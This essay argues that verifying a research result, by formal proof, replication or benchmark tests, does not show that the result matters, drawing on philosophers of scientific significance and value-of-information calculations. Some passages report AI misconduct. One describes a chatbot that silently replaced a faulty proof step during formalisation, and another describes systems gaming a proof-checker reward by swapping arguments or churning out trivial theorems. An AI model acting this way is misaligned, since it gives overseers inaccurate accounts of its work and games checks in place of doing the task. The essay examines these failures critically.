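# Why verifying a research result does not show that it matters

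## What does checking a research result show, and what does it leave open?

Verifying a research result means testing whether it is correct by a stated standard. The result can be any specific claim, such as a theorem, a measured effect, or a method that works. Mathematicians verify a theorem by going through its proof or having a computer do so. Medical researchers repeat a trial on new patients. Analysts rerun the original code on the original data to see whether they get the same numbers.

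Some correct results change what a field believes or how a hospital treats its patients, but a great many change almost nothing. A result's significance, or importance, is how much it matters to other research or to people's aims, and verification does not test for it. This caused little trouble when checking was slow, because few people would spend a month checking a result they did not care about. AI has made it much easier to both produce and check results. In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) expect software to do most of the checking of such output, if it is checked at all.

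A deliberately silly theorem shows how far apart correctness and importance can be. Take two 50-digit numbers, picked without thought, and add them:

```
  48209173655930284716204739586177391502846621093847
+ 27196403581186057429883021467510944288635507318296
= 75405577237116342146087761053688335791482128412143
```

There are about 4 × 10⁹⁹ such pairs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so almost certainly nobody had written this sum down before. The sum is a new theorem of arithmetic that a computer can prove in one line, but nobody needs it. It is an extreme example of a peripheral result, meaning a correct result that changes little in what anyone understands, decides or can do.

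It is easy to confuse whether a result is correct, whether it answers the question somebody meant to ask, and whether the answer matters. The 50-digit sum is correct and answers the intended question, but the answer does not matter.

### What the main kinds of check certify

The strictest check is formal proof. The author writes both the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic and a short list of axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* includes a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 consisting of a single command, which in effect tells Lean to work out the answer. The same command proves the 50-digit sum. Longer proofs leave more room for gaps. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add new axioms, so a careful reader also has Lean list every axiom the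 proof relies on. For high-stakes cases, a stricter tool builds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves the theorem written in a separate trusted file. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, as code that may be written to mislead. A proof that passes all these checks is about as certain as anything in research.

The standard vocabulary for work with data comes from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). A study is reproducible if the same data and code give the same numbers again. Rerunning the code therefore shows that the published figures came from that analysis, but not that the analysis was sensible, because any mistake in the code will be repeated too. A study is replicable if other researchers, asking the same question, collect fresh data and find something consistent. Replication is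 better evidence about the world, but the National Academies note that the outcome is often a matter of degree, and that a failed replication sometimes reveals a real but previously unknown source of variation. Whether the finding holds for other people or in other settings is a further question, which they call generalizability.

Machine-learning researchers rely on held-out tests, in which they train a system on part of their data and score it on the rest. A good score shows that the system has done more than memorise, and suggests that it will do about as well on new cases of the same kind. Both conclusions depend on the system not having seen the test, which is hard to guarantee once the answers are online. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a Google DeepMind collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, lists this kind of leakage among the main weaknesses of existing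 benchmarks. A test can also check too little. Eigner and colleagues point to a benchmark for AI-written code. When researchers made its tests more thorough, a substantial share of the programs that had counted as correct failed.

### Whether the check was about the right thing

Each of these procedures checks a particular object, such as a formal statement, a script, or a set of test cases. Eigner and colleagues distinguish between the claim an author makes in words, the artefact someone runs, and the resulting verdict. A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but it has no access to what the author meant, so someone needs to check separately that the artefact matches the claim.

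Statement fidelity means that the statement checked is the one the question was about. Under the strict definition in Eigner and colleagues, the artefact must concern the same objects, rest on the same assumptions and reach the same conclusion, down to the numbers. It must also keep phrases such as "for every" and "there exists" in the same order. Even rounding can cause a mismatch. In one of their examples, they tested the claim that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* from zero upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.36788. Lean can prove the claim false if "0.37" means exactly 0.37 and true if it means 0.37 after rounding, but only the person who wrote the claim knows which was intended.

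More serious mismatches between a formal statement and the intended claim are easy to produce, by accident or on purpose. *Did you prove it?*, a guide from the Lean community for people who believe they have proved something, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement about something else, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" after the famous claim about prime numbers, and prove it. Lean even lets users redefine the whole numbers, so a statement that appears to be about them may not be.

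*Formal Conjectures* audited 100 of its statements and found 14 that did not match their sources. Half of the 14 were still sensible problems, at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended. This is the dangerous kind of mismatch, because a system could get credit for solving an easier problem. Across the collection of 7,559 statements, contributors have fixed 291 mismatches. These numbers are tolerable, but they come from a project in which people with the relevant expertise review every contribution.

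Sometimes the question itself is unclear. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some of them loosely worded. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how AI systems solved one reading of that problem before anyone had established which reading Erdős meant. Participants in an online forum then agreed on the intended version, and a user asked GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, to extend the argument to that version. Problem #728 became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognised as solved by AI on its own, with no earlier solution in print.

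A check can also confirm the right theorem without confirming the proof that an author wrote for it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a faulty proof, which factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked for that proof in Lean. The chatbot corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The same thing happened at a much larger scale in OpenAI's 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" in finite time. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function where the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean version proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and its formal statement came from *Formal Conjectures*, which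 included it before the proof existed. But they argue that a reader cannot infer from the code that every lemma in the paper holds.

They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case limit, and the audit above suggests that ordinary cases are manageable. Because of this limit, a person has to settle some questions of fidelity by saying what was meant.

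The mathematician Terence Tao announced a public registry of Lean-verified mathematics in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new. He wrote that a reader needs to confirm three things about a claimed proof: it passes Lean's check, it contains no cheats such as added axioms, and its formal statement matches the informal description. A proof of the 50-digit sum would meet all three conditions.

### Statistical significance is a different thing

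Outside mathematics, the term "statistically significant" makes the confusion worse, because readers often take "significant" in its ordinary sense of "important." Researchers call a finding statistically significant when the data would be surprising if there were no real effect. They measure this surprise with the p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, assuming no effect and a sound statistical model. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

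Suppose a trial gives a drug to 200,000 patients and a placebo to another 200,000. At the end the treated group's average blood pressure is lower by 0.2 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and individual readings in both groups have a standard deviation of 15. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two averages would wobble from one such trial to the next by chance, is

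$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{200{,}000}+\frac{15^2}{200{,}000}} \approx 0.047 \text{ mmHg.}$$

The observed difference is about 4.2 times its standard error, a ratio called the z-score. If the drug did nothing, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would turn up in roughly one trial in 40,000. So if the trial was run properly, the effect is almost certainly real.

The drop in blood pressure is also far too small for any doctor to act on. Clinicians record blood pressure in whole millimetres, and one person's readings vary by several millimetres over a day. If you pick one patient at random from each group, the treated patient will have the lower pressure about 50.4% of the time. The p-value is tiny because there are so many patients. Conversely, with 50 patients in each group, a drop of 5 mmHg, which a doctor might well care about, gives a z-score of only 1.7 and misses the 0.05 threshold.

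The American Statistical Association thought the misunderstanding common enough to issue a formal statement, which Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) introduced in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. One of its six principles is that a p-value measures neither the size of an effect nor the importance of a result. Even a tiny effect will give a small p-value if the sample is large enough. Another principle is that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true. In the drug example, confidence that the effect is "real" therefore depends partly on the design of the trial. Wasserstein and Lazar add that statisticians had been giving the same warnings for decades, with little success.

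### When AI does the research

An automated researcher is an AI system that chooses or carries out research with little human help. OpenAI's October release shows what one can do. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them, each of which took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. On the results' importance, The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with a mathematician's opinion that the same work from a human would earn "an instant Fields Medal", the field's best-known prize. OpenAI did not rank the results, and its spokesperson left their scientific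 value to the wider community to judge (王, 2026, *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*).

These checks can also be used to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely in future. A verifiable reward is given when an automatic check accepts the model's output, such as when a proof compiles or a program passes its tests. These rewards are inexpensive and consistent, and they need no human grader.

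Checks are also proxies, meaning measurable things that stand in for what people actually want. Doctors, for example, track blood pressure because they want to prevent strokes. Goodhart's law holds that a proxy tends to become a worse measure of the real goal once people or machines make it a target. The Lean translations already show this problem on a small scale. Eigner and colleagues point out that if the only measure of success is whether Lean accepts the file, an AI system will keep revising until it does, and it gains as much by replacing the author's argument as by translating it. A system rewarded for every new theorem that passes the check could score highly by proving unimportant sums of 50-digit numbers.

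When setting up a reward, developers can choose problems that mathematicians already want solved, as OpenAI did. A verified answer then has whatever importance the question had, but that importance comes from somebody judging the question worth asking before any check took place. Lists of open problems are an uneven record of such judgements. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study of 700 Erdős conjectures labelled open, in which eight of the 13 that the researchers classed as addressed turned out to have solutions in the literature already.

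The 50-digit sum proves that a result can pass every check and still not matter. The thesis also includes a contestable prediction that an automated researcher rewarded only for verified results will produce large amounts of correct but peripheral work unless something else supplies the judgement of what matters. This prediction would fail if importance turned out to be checkable, or if the habit of producing true results also brought good judgement.

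## What makes a true result important?

Several philosophers and scientists have tried to explain what makes one true result more important than another, but they disagree about where to look for the answer. They mostly had a practical choice in mind, such as which facts to collect, which theorems to prove or which laboratories to fund.

In his 1917 Munich lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that no science can establish its own importance. Every science takes the rules of logic and method for granted, which did not trouble him much. It also assumes that its results are "worth being known", which no experiment or proof can show. Physicists and astronomers assume that the laws of the cosmos are worth knowing. Doctors assume that they should preserve life and reduce suffering, but medical science cannot determine whether they should prolong the life of a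 dying patient who begs them to stop.

Weber also mentions the seventeenth-century Dutch naturalist Jan Swammerdam, who offered the anatomy of a louse as proof of God's providence. A modern entomologist can confirm what Swammerdam saw under the microscope without sharing his reason for caring about it.

Weber's argument is hard to fault, but it gives little help to someone who has two verified results and time to read only one. He traces the choice back to a person's "ultimate position towards life", but two people with the same position can still disagree about which enzyme to study. He accepts that once people have settled on an aim, they can use research to find out what would serve it, much as a lawyer can say which rule achieves a given end without saying whether there should be laws at all.

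### Facts that answer a problem

In *Science and Method* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré started from the fact that scientists don't have time to study everything, so they have to choose. He thought that physicists, historians and mathematicians all face much the same choice. In the first chapter, *The Choice of Facts*, he discusses the novelist Leo Tolstoy's complaint that science for its own sake might as well mean counting the ladybirds on the planet.

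Poincaré argues that the most valuable facts are the ones scientists can use many times, because they are likely to come up again. He imagines a world with 60 billion chemical elements, all equally common, instead of a few dozen. Almost every pebble would consist of an unknown substance, and whatever a chemist learned from one pebble would be useless for the next.

Poincaré's criterion explains why the 50-digit sum from the previous section is unimportant. The rule for carrying digits comes up in almost every addition, but that particular sum will probably never come up again. The criterion works less well for events that happened only once, such as the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The physics of impacts recurs, but palaeontologists also care a great deal about what happened on that occasion.

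The philosopher Karl Popper argues in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that a truth matters if it answers a problem. Every line of the multiplication table is true, but it doesn't help someone stuck on a question in topology. A judge who asks a witness for "the whole truth" wants as much relevant truth as the witness can offer, so a witness who offers truisms instead is a poor one. Popper prefers a bold attempt at an interesting problem, even if it soon proves false, to a list of true but uninteresting statements.

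Popper thought that something like a measure of significance was possible in the natural sciences. A theory that rules out more possibilities is less probable before anyone tests it, but it explains more if it holds up. The forecast "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" is certain to be true but useless to a farmer. "Twelve millimetres will fall between three and four o'clock" could easily be wrong, which is partly why it would be useful if it were right.

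Improbability alone does not make a result important. If you toss a coin 1,000 times and write down the results, the chance of that exact sequence was 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹, but the list explains nothing. Improbability also doesn't help to rank theorems. A theorem follows from its axioms with certainty, so neither the 50-digit sum nor Fermat's Last Theorem is improbable at all. Popper was aware of both limits. He applied the measure only to the natural sciences, and he said that interest is relative to our problems. In mathematics he could only ask for problems that are difficult, fertile and fairly deep, which are terms that also need explaining.

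### Do trivial truths have any value?

Popper believed everyone accepts that truth alone is not enough, but philosophers still argue about what follows from this. Suppose somebody counts the world's ladybirds. If inquiry aims at truth, the count ought to be progress, because people now know one more truth. Many philosophers find this absurd and conclude that inquiry must aim at something narrower, such as significant truth.

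One possible reply is that the count has some value, but too little to justify the effort of obtaining it. In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2014), Nick Treanor instead replies that the objection confuses the complexity of a sentence with the complexity of the truth it expresses. The number of ladybirds and Newton's law of gravitation can each be stated in one line, but the law may contain vastly more truth. If it does, people who prefer the law may just be preferring more truth to less.

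Treanor's reply works against the quick version of the objection, but using it to rank results requires a way to measure how much truth a sentence contains. Counting the truths that follow from the sentence does not work. The philosopher P. D. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, points out that most inquiries could lead to infinitely many truths. If there are exactly a billion ladybirds, then there are fewer than a billion and one, fewer than a billion and two, and so on for ever. Newton's law also has infinitely many consequences, so counting consequences would rank it equal to the statement about ladybirds.

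### Connections within mathematics

In 1940, the English mathematician G. H. Hardy proposed a standard from within mathematics for judging whether a theorem is "serious", a word he preferred to "important". He considered a theorem serious if it connects significant ideas, and an idea significant if it has natural and illuminating links with many other mathematical ideas. Practical use is not part of this standard. A serious theorem will often have large consequences within mathematics, but Hardy treated these as evidence of its seriousness rather than what makes it serious. He compared them to Shakespeare's enormous influence on the English language, which was not what made Shakespeare a good poet.

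Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers is an example of an important result. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add one, dividing the answer by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. The answer must therefore have a prime factor that is missing from the list, so no finite list is complete. The theorem matters throughout arithmetic because every whole number above one is either a prime or a product of primes.

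Hardy compares this with a curiosity from a book of mathematical recreations. Leaving aside palindromes, only two four-digit numbers are multiples of their own reversals:

$$8712 = 4 \times 2178, \qquad 9801 = 9 \times 1089.$$

This is just as certain as Euclid's theorem, and Hardy thought it belonged in a puzzle column.

Hardy names two qualities of serious theorems, generality and depth. A theorem is general if the same idea turns up in proofs of many kinds and the theorem extends to further cases. For example, the ancient proof that no fraction equals the square root of 2 needs little change to cover the square roots of 3 and 5. To explain depth, Hardy pictures mathematical ideas in layers, with some questions answerable only by using ideas from lower layers. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes needs only the idea of divisibility. The theorem that estimates how many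 primes lie below a very large number is deeper, because mathematicians had to draw on the theory of functions to reach it.

Hardy admitted that he could define neither generality nor depth precisely, and his own examples raise problems for both. He says that Euclid's theorem is very important but not very deep, so depth cannot be essential. His curiosity about numbers that are multiples of their reversals also turns out to be fairly general. Adding nines in the middle gives 4 × 21978 = 87912, then 4 × 219978 = 879912, and so on without end. Hardy would presumably say that this is not a *significant* generalisation, but significance is what he set out to explain. He ends up relying on mathematicians to recognise significant ideas after years of working with them. They may well be able to, but an outsider learns very little from this about what they are recognising.

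He also accidentally gives an example of a peripheral result. While arguing that engineers have no use for infinitely many primes, he says there are 50,847,478 primes below a billion. The correct number is 50,847,534, but the error does not affect his argument. His wider claim that the best mathematics is almost wholly useless is now much harder to defend, because everyday encryption systems rely on large primes. Far more people depend on the ideas in Euclid's theorem than did in 1940, although the theorem is no truer or deeper than it was then.

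### Judging a field from inside and from outside

Hardy wrote about one subject, but comparing results from different sciences is harder, because one science may do well what another does badly. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, held that scientific value has three components: accuracy, systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of the subject matter. Systematic importance is roughly how much a result bears on the wider structure of theory. Polanyi thought that living things were much more interesting than the lifeless objects of physics, but that physics made up for this by being more exact than biology and by the wide scope of its theories.

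Polanyi judged originality separately from importance. He thought the discovery of Neptune was daring and ingenious but had no great systematic importance. A contribution also has to be plausible before scientists will take it seriously. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a respected physicist, reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it up to a hundred electron volts of energy, which would have been revolutionary if true. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating. Polanyi concluded that they had missed nothing by ignoring it.

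Polanyi did not specify how to weigh the three components against each other, such as how much accuracy would make up for a dull subject. But he thought that researchers who value exactness and system above everything may end up describing their subject in terms that leave out whatever made it interesting. Verification mostly concerns accuracy and does not measure the interest of the subject, which for Polanyi begins with what people care about before they do any science. He left the scientific community to weigh the components, and accepted that it sometimes suppresses good work.

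Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had less faith in specialists as judges of their own fields. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), he asked how a government should divide money between sciences that have little in common. He separated internal criteria, which concern how well scientists are doing the work, from external criteria, which concern why anyone should do it.

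Weinberg's two internal criteria are whether the field is ready for progress and whether its scientists are competent. Experts in the field can judge both. The external criteria are technological, social and scientific merit, and Weinberg did not think a field's own experts could settle these. A panel of oceanographers assessing oceanography will recommend more oceanography. By his definition of scientific merit, the best field, other things being equal, is the one that contributes most to the sciences around it. Here he drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had warned that a branch of mathematics too far from its empirical origins could become "baroque", a mass of details that interest only the people working on them.

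Weinberg tried out his criteria on five fields. His verdicts were roughly these:

| Field | Ready and well staffed? | Value to other sciences | Value to technology and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Yes, on both counts | A+ | Very high, especially for medicine |
| High-energy physics | Yes, with the best people | Low | Almost none, except as a vehicle for international cooperation |
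| Nuclear energy | Yes | Wide, on its basic side | Very high |
| Behavioural sciences | Good people, but no clear way to attack the main problems | Strong links with one another | Relevant to every part of life |
| Crewed spaceflight | Competent people, but doubts about how well humans tolerate space | Low | Low, apart from prestige and possible military uses |

Weinberg admitted that he was biased towards nuclear energy, his own field. Victor Weisskopf, who ran CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, replied to the low marks for high-energy physics. He and Weinberg debated the marks in *Two Open Letters* (1964), published in the magazine *Physics Today*.

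Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria, including Weinberg's definition of scientific merit, but reached the opposite conclusion. Protons and neutrons make up the nuclei of all ordinary matter, so he could not see how their structure could be remote from the rest of science. Recent work in the field had also overturned physicists' assumptions about symmetry in nature. Weinberg replied that hardly any other science needed these discoveries to make progress. He contrasted them with quantum mechanics, which removed a major obstacle in 1926, when the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up research across the physical sciences.

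Weisskopf and Weinberg were using the same words for different things. Weisskopf wanted to know what everything is made of, whether or not a chemist could use the answer, while Weinberg was asking which discoveries would help other scientists in their work. More data about protons would not have settled this difference, though it might have changed how well the field did by either standard.

### Tracing significance back to its source

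Under Weinberg's rule, a field earns merit by helping its neighbours, but that help is only worth much if the neighbours' work matters. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a way to find where this chain of dependence begins. As Magnus recounts, Kitcher once treated scientific significance as unproblematic, but by the time he published *Science, Truth, and Democracy* in 2001, he thought that it always depends on what people care about.

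Kitcher uses a significance graph, a diagram of questions, claims, techniques and equipment connected by arrows. To draw one, you start with a question that researchers are working on and ask why they want the answer. You write down the reason and draw an arrow from it to the question, which shows that the question gets its significance from that reason. Then you ask why the reason matters, and continue until you reach something that people want for its own sake or for a practical purpose.

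Magnus draws a diagram of the questions in syphilis research done before anyone knew the cause of the disease. At the top is the question of how to keep people healthy. To do that, doctors need to know how to treat syphilis, and to treat it they would like to know its cause. Researchers were also studying how cases varied with climate and season, hoping to find clues to the cause or to a treatment. So the question about climate has arrows coming in from the questions about cause and treatment.

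In 1905 researchers identified the bacterium that causes syphilis. They then had reason to study the bacterium instead of the climate. Nobody had refuted the earlier studies, and a correct finding about syphilis and the seasons was still true, but it no longer helped with the problem that had made it worth having.

Every graph needs a starting point. Some starting points are practical, such as wanting to be healthy, and others, according to Kitcher, come from natural curiosity. A child who looks up at a *Tyrannosaurus* skeleton wants to know what dinosaurs were like, and Magnus sees no need for a further reason. By including curiosity, Kitcher avoids reducing science to whatever is useful. But curiosity is also the weakest part of his account, because he says little about what it is or why it should matter so much.

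The graphs also have gaps, because they show that a question matters but not how much, and they do not combine the wishes of people who care about different things. Kitcher addresses this by imagining an ideal discussion in which citizens learn about one another's preferences, agree on priorities, hear from experts which projects might serve them, and vote. He thinks a well-run science would allocate its effort as if citizens had held this discussion, though he does not expect them to hold it. Magnus argues that even this ideal would not give basic research a precise agenda.

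Another philosopher, Jeremy Simon, thought Kitcher's view was absurd in its consequences. If science aims at significant truth, and significance depends on the community, then a scientist's work could stop being science because of events on the other side of the world. In Magnus's version of the example, an epidemiologist is recording syphilis cases in the tropics when somebody elsewhere finds the bacterium that causes the disease. Magnus answers that Simon has mistaken an account of what science aims at for a test of what counts as science. The epidemiologist is still doing science, but few people now need the results.

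Elizabeth Anderson (1995), in *Knowledge, Human Interests, and Objectivity in Feminist Epistemology*, argues that a collection of true statements can mislead by leaving out what matters. Suppose a history of a dam records how much concrete it took and how much power it produces, but never mentions the villages that the reservoir flooded. A fact-checker could read every line and find no mistakes. To call the history incomplete, a critic has to say what it should cover, and that depends partly on what people have reason to care about. Anderson therefore thinks that researchers need to justify a theory's significance as well as its truth.

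Anderson's critics fear that this lets researchers believe whatever suits their politics. She thinks they misunderstand how values and evidence interact. Values can help researchers choose the question and see what a full answer must include, but the evidence still determines the answer. This seems right, but it does not resolve conflicts between interests. The engineers and the displaced villagers might want quite different histories of the dam, both of them accurate.

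### Structure or purpose?

Hardy and Kitcher disagree about whether importance depends on people's interests. Hardy thought that a theorem's importance comes from its place in the structure of mathematics, whatever anyone wants from it, while Kitcher thinks that a result is significant only in relation to somebody's interests.

The best argument for Hardy's side is that people seem to discover importance, and can be wrong about it. Mathematicians discovered that prime numbers are central to arithmetic because the whole numbers are built from them, and they would have found the same thing if they had only wanted to keep accounts. Whole communities also seem to overlook important results, which is hard to explain if importance is just a matter of what interests people. The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout apply a similar view to science. They hold that truths about the physical or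 social structure of the world are worth having in themselves, and that this gave physicists a reason to look for the Higgs boson even if nothing practical came of it.

Defenders of Kitcher's view can ask which structures count. Magnus considers the suggestion that a truth is significant if it helps people discover further truths. A better filing system for trivia would do that, so the further truths must also be significant, which makes the definition circular. Circular definitions can still be useful. Google's original method for ranking web pages gave a page a high score if other high-scoring pages linked to it, and that definition produces usable rankings. But it depends only on the pattern of links, so a large, tightly linked collection of chess problems could also score highly. Hardy would have rejected that result at once, based on a judgement that can't be derived from the links.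 Magnus also objects that Bishop and Trout assert the intrinsic value of such truths without arguing for it.

Kitcher's view also allows for mistakes about importance. Once people want to cure syphilis, whether climate records will help is a question of fact, and everyone working on a cure can get it wrong. Decision theorists likewise can calculate the value of information, meaning the expected gain from learning something before making a decision, only after somebody has said what the decision is meant to achieve. Structure explains much of how importance passes from one result to another. Hardy's side has more trouble explaining where importance starts without mentioning what anybody wants to know or do, and Kitcher has the better case on that point.

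Hardy and Kitcher both think a result's importance depends on its relation to something outside it. Hardy looks to its connections with other mathematical ideas, and Kitcher to the questions that people want answered.

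## Can importance be checked the way correctness can?

If a result's importance depends on its relation to something outside it, then checking the result alone cannot show that it is important. The argument has five steps:

1. To verify a result, someone compares it with a stated standard, such as the rules of a proof system or the numbers in a dataset.
2. The record of the check therefore consists of the result, the standard and the verdict.
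3. A result's significance depends on how it bears on other results, on people's aims and on future uses.
4. Those relations can differ while the record stays the same.
5. So the record does not settle how significant the result is.

Steps 1 and 2 only define verification. A critic could reject step 3 by agreeing with Bishop and Trout that truths about the structure of the world are worth having in themselves. Even then, verification would not show that the record matters, because neither a proof checker nor a replication tests whether a truth is about the structure of the world.

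The studies of syphilis and climate support step 4 more clearly than a comparison of the 50-digit sum with Euclid's theorem about primes, because the discovery of the bacterium made the studies matter much less without changing a word or number in them. Lean will accept a proof of either the sum or the theorem, but each record includes the statement, and any mathematician can see from the two statements which one matters more. She can do this because she knows how much of arithmetic depends on the primes, which is not in the record.

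A verified result is still more likely to be important than an unverified one, since false results are seldom much use. The argument rules out only checks based on the result alone. Decision theorists have a procedure that also takes account of people's aims and existing knowledge, which might do better.

### What a study is worth to someone with a decision to make

To calculate the value of information, you work out how well you would do by choosing now, then how well you would do on average by choosing after the study, and subtract:

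$$\text{value of a study}=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(d,\theta)\mid y\big]\Big]-\max_{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(d,\theta)\big]$$

Here *d* is the action you choose, *θ* is the fact you are unsure of, *y* is what the study finds, and *U* is how good the outcome is. 𝔼 is an average weighted by probability. In *Value of Information*, Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019) write the same quantity as a reduction in expected loss.

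Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to approve a treatment. On present evidence it helps with probability 0.9, which would be a gain of 10 units of health, and otherwise it does harm, which would be a loss of 50. Withholding it gives 0. Approval is therefore worth

$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times 50=4,$$

so the regulator should approve. If the probability of helping is *p*, approval is worth 60*p* − 50, which is above zero only when *p* is more than 5/6, or about 0.83.

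A perfect test would show nine times in ten that the treatment helps, and the regulator would approve it and gain 10. Otherwise the regulator would withhold it and get 0. The average is 9, so the test is worth 9 − 4 = 5, which is the most any study of this question could be worth to the regulator. Heath, Hunink and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials*, describe this value as the chance of making the wrong decision multiplied by the benefit of changing it, which here is 0.1 × 50 = 5.

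A study can also be flawless and worth nothing. Suppose a team runs a large randomised trial without error and others replicate it, but it concerns a minor side effect and can only move the regulator's probability estimate from 0.9 to either 0.88 or 0.92. The regulator will approve the treatment either way. Approval is worth 2.8 after the worse result and 5.2 after the better one. The two results must be equally likely because the present estimate is halfway between them, so the expected value is 4, the same as without the trial.

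Most real trials fall between these two. For example, a trial might give a good result 90% of the time if the treatment helps, and a bad result 80% of the time if it does harm. After a bad result, the probability that the treatment helps drops to about 0.53, so the regulator withholds the treatment. This trial is worth 3.1. The table shows how its value varies when the trial stays the same and something else changes.

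| Loss if the treatment does harm | Probability that it helps, before the trial | The same, after a bad result | Probability needed to approve | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 |

In the second row the harm is mild, so the regulator would approve the treatment even after a bad result. In the third, earlier evidence is so favourable that one bad result wouldn't outweigh it. Someone auditing the trial would find the same protocol, error rates and data in every row. The study doesn't contain the payoffs, which come from the regulator's goals, or the starting probability (the prior), which comes from earlier evidence.

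The third row illustrates a pattern that the epidemiology paper *Rounding up the usual suspects* describes. Studies are often most valuable when the hypothesis is neither very likely nor very unlikely beforehand. If it was very unlikely, readers will probably dismiss a positive result as a false alarm and carry on as before.

Heath and colleagues multiply the value per patient by the number of people who could benefit, then subtract the cost of the trial. Before costs, the same trial is worth a thousand times as much for a disease with 200,000 patients as for one with 200. They contrast this method with the usual one, in which researchers choose a sample size that keeps false positives below 5% and false negatives below 10 or 20%. Those limits make errors rarer, but they don't depend on whether the answer would change anyone's treatment. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey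 of machines that automate research, King (2026) similarly warns that a perfectly randomised experiment can answer an unimportant question.

### Research with no decision attached

The calculation works well for a regulator with two options, but a lot of research does not fit it. Jackson and colleagues faced this problem with estimates of how many people in Britain have HIV. Many policies draw on those estimates, so there was no single decision whose loss they could quantify. Instead, they treated uncertainty as the loss and valued new data by how much they expected it to narrow the estimate. This shows which data would help most with a given estimate. But to compare that benefit with the cost of collecting the data, somebody still has to say how much they would pay for a narrower estimate.

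Pure mathematics fits the formula even worse. A number theorist rarely has a decision that depends on whether a conjecture is true. Standard probability theory also assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from their beliefs. Such a reasoner would learn nothing from a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the formula would give the proof a value of zero, the same as the 50-digit sum. Because of this fault, the formula can't measure the value of most of what Hardy cared about.

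The method also needs a complete list of options. *Value of information four examples*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats choosing a career as more of a search problem, since listing the possible careers is probably harder than picking one. Research often adds options that nobody had listed. Pfizer tested sildenafil as a treatment for angina and ended up selling it as Viagra. A calculation that considered only angina would have missed most of the trials' eventual value.

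Value of information is therefore a good measure of one kind of importance, which is how much a result matters to a decision that somebody has already described. Even for such a decision, most of the inputs to the calculation come from outside the study.

### Writing importance into the specification

If importance depends on people's aims, a natural response is to state those aims precisely and have a computer check each result against them.

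Health economists do something close to this. In an example from Heath and colleagues, a treatment costs $200,000 and provides 12 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a unit that combines how long people live with how healthy they are. If society will pay $50,000 for one QALY, the net benefit is

$$12\times \$50{,}000-\$200{,}000=\$400{,}000.$$

Anyone can check that sum. But if society will pay only $15,000 per QALY, the same treatment makes a net loss of $20,000. The United Kingdom has used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, according to *Value of Information* (Minelli and Baio, 2015). No trial of the treatment could have shown that this range was right. Somebody had to decide how much public money a year of healthy life is worth, and anyone checking the sum takes that decision as given.

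AI research systems depend on the same kind of input. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) points out that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves computer programs by generating and testing variants, needs a human expert to define a clear measure of success in advance. King gives a formula for choosing the experiment with the highest expected utility, and recommends that the utility reflect the expected scientific importance of what the experiment would reveal. This is sensible, but a person has to put that importance into the formula.

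Computer scientists had a version of this argument in the 1970s, about whether programmers could prove their software correct. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, observed that what people need from a program is informal while the program itself is formal, so someone has to take an informal step between the two that no formal proof can cover. They added that a proof that a program meets its specification is only worth something if the programmers derived the two independently. In practice, programmers often adjust one to fit the other. Importance has the same problem, because researchers who write the criterion after seeing their result can always make sure that the result passes.

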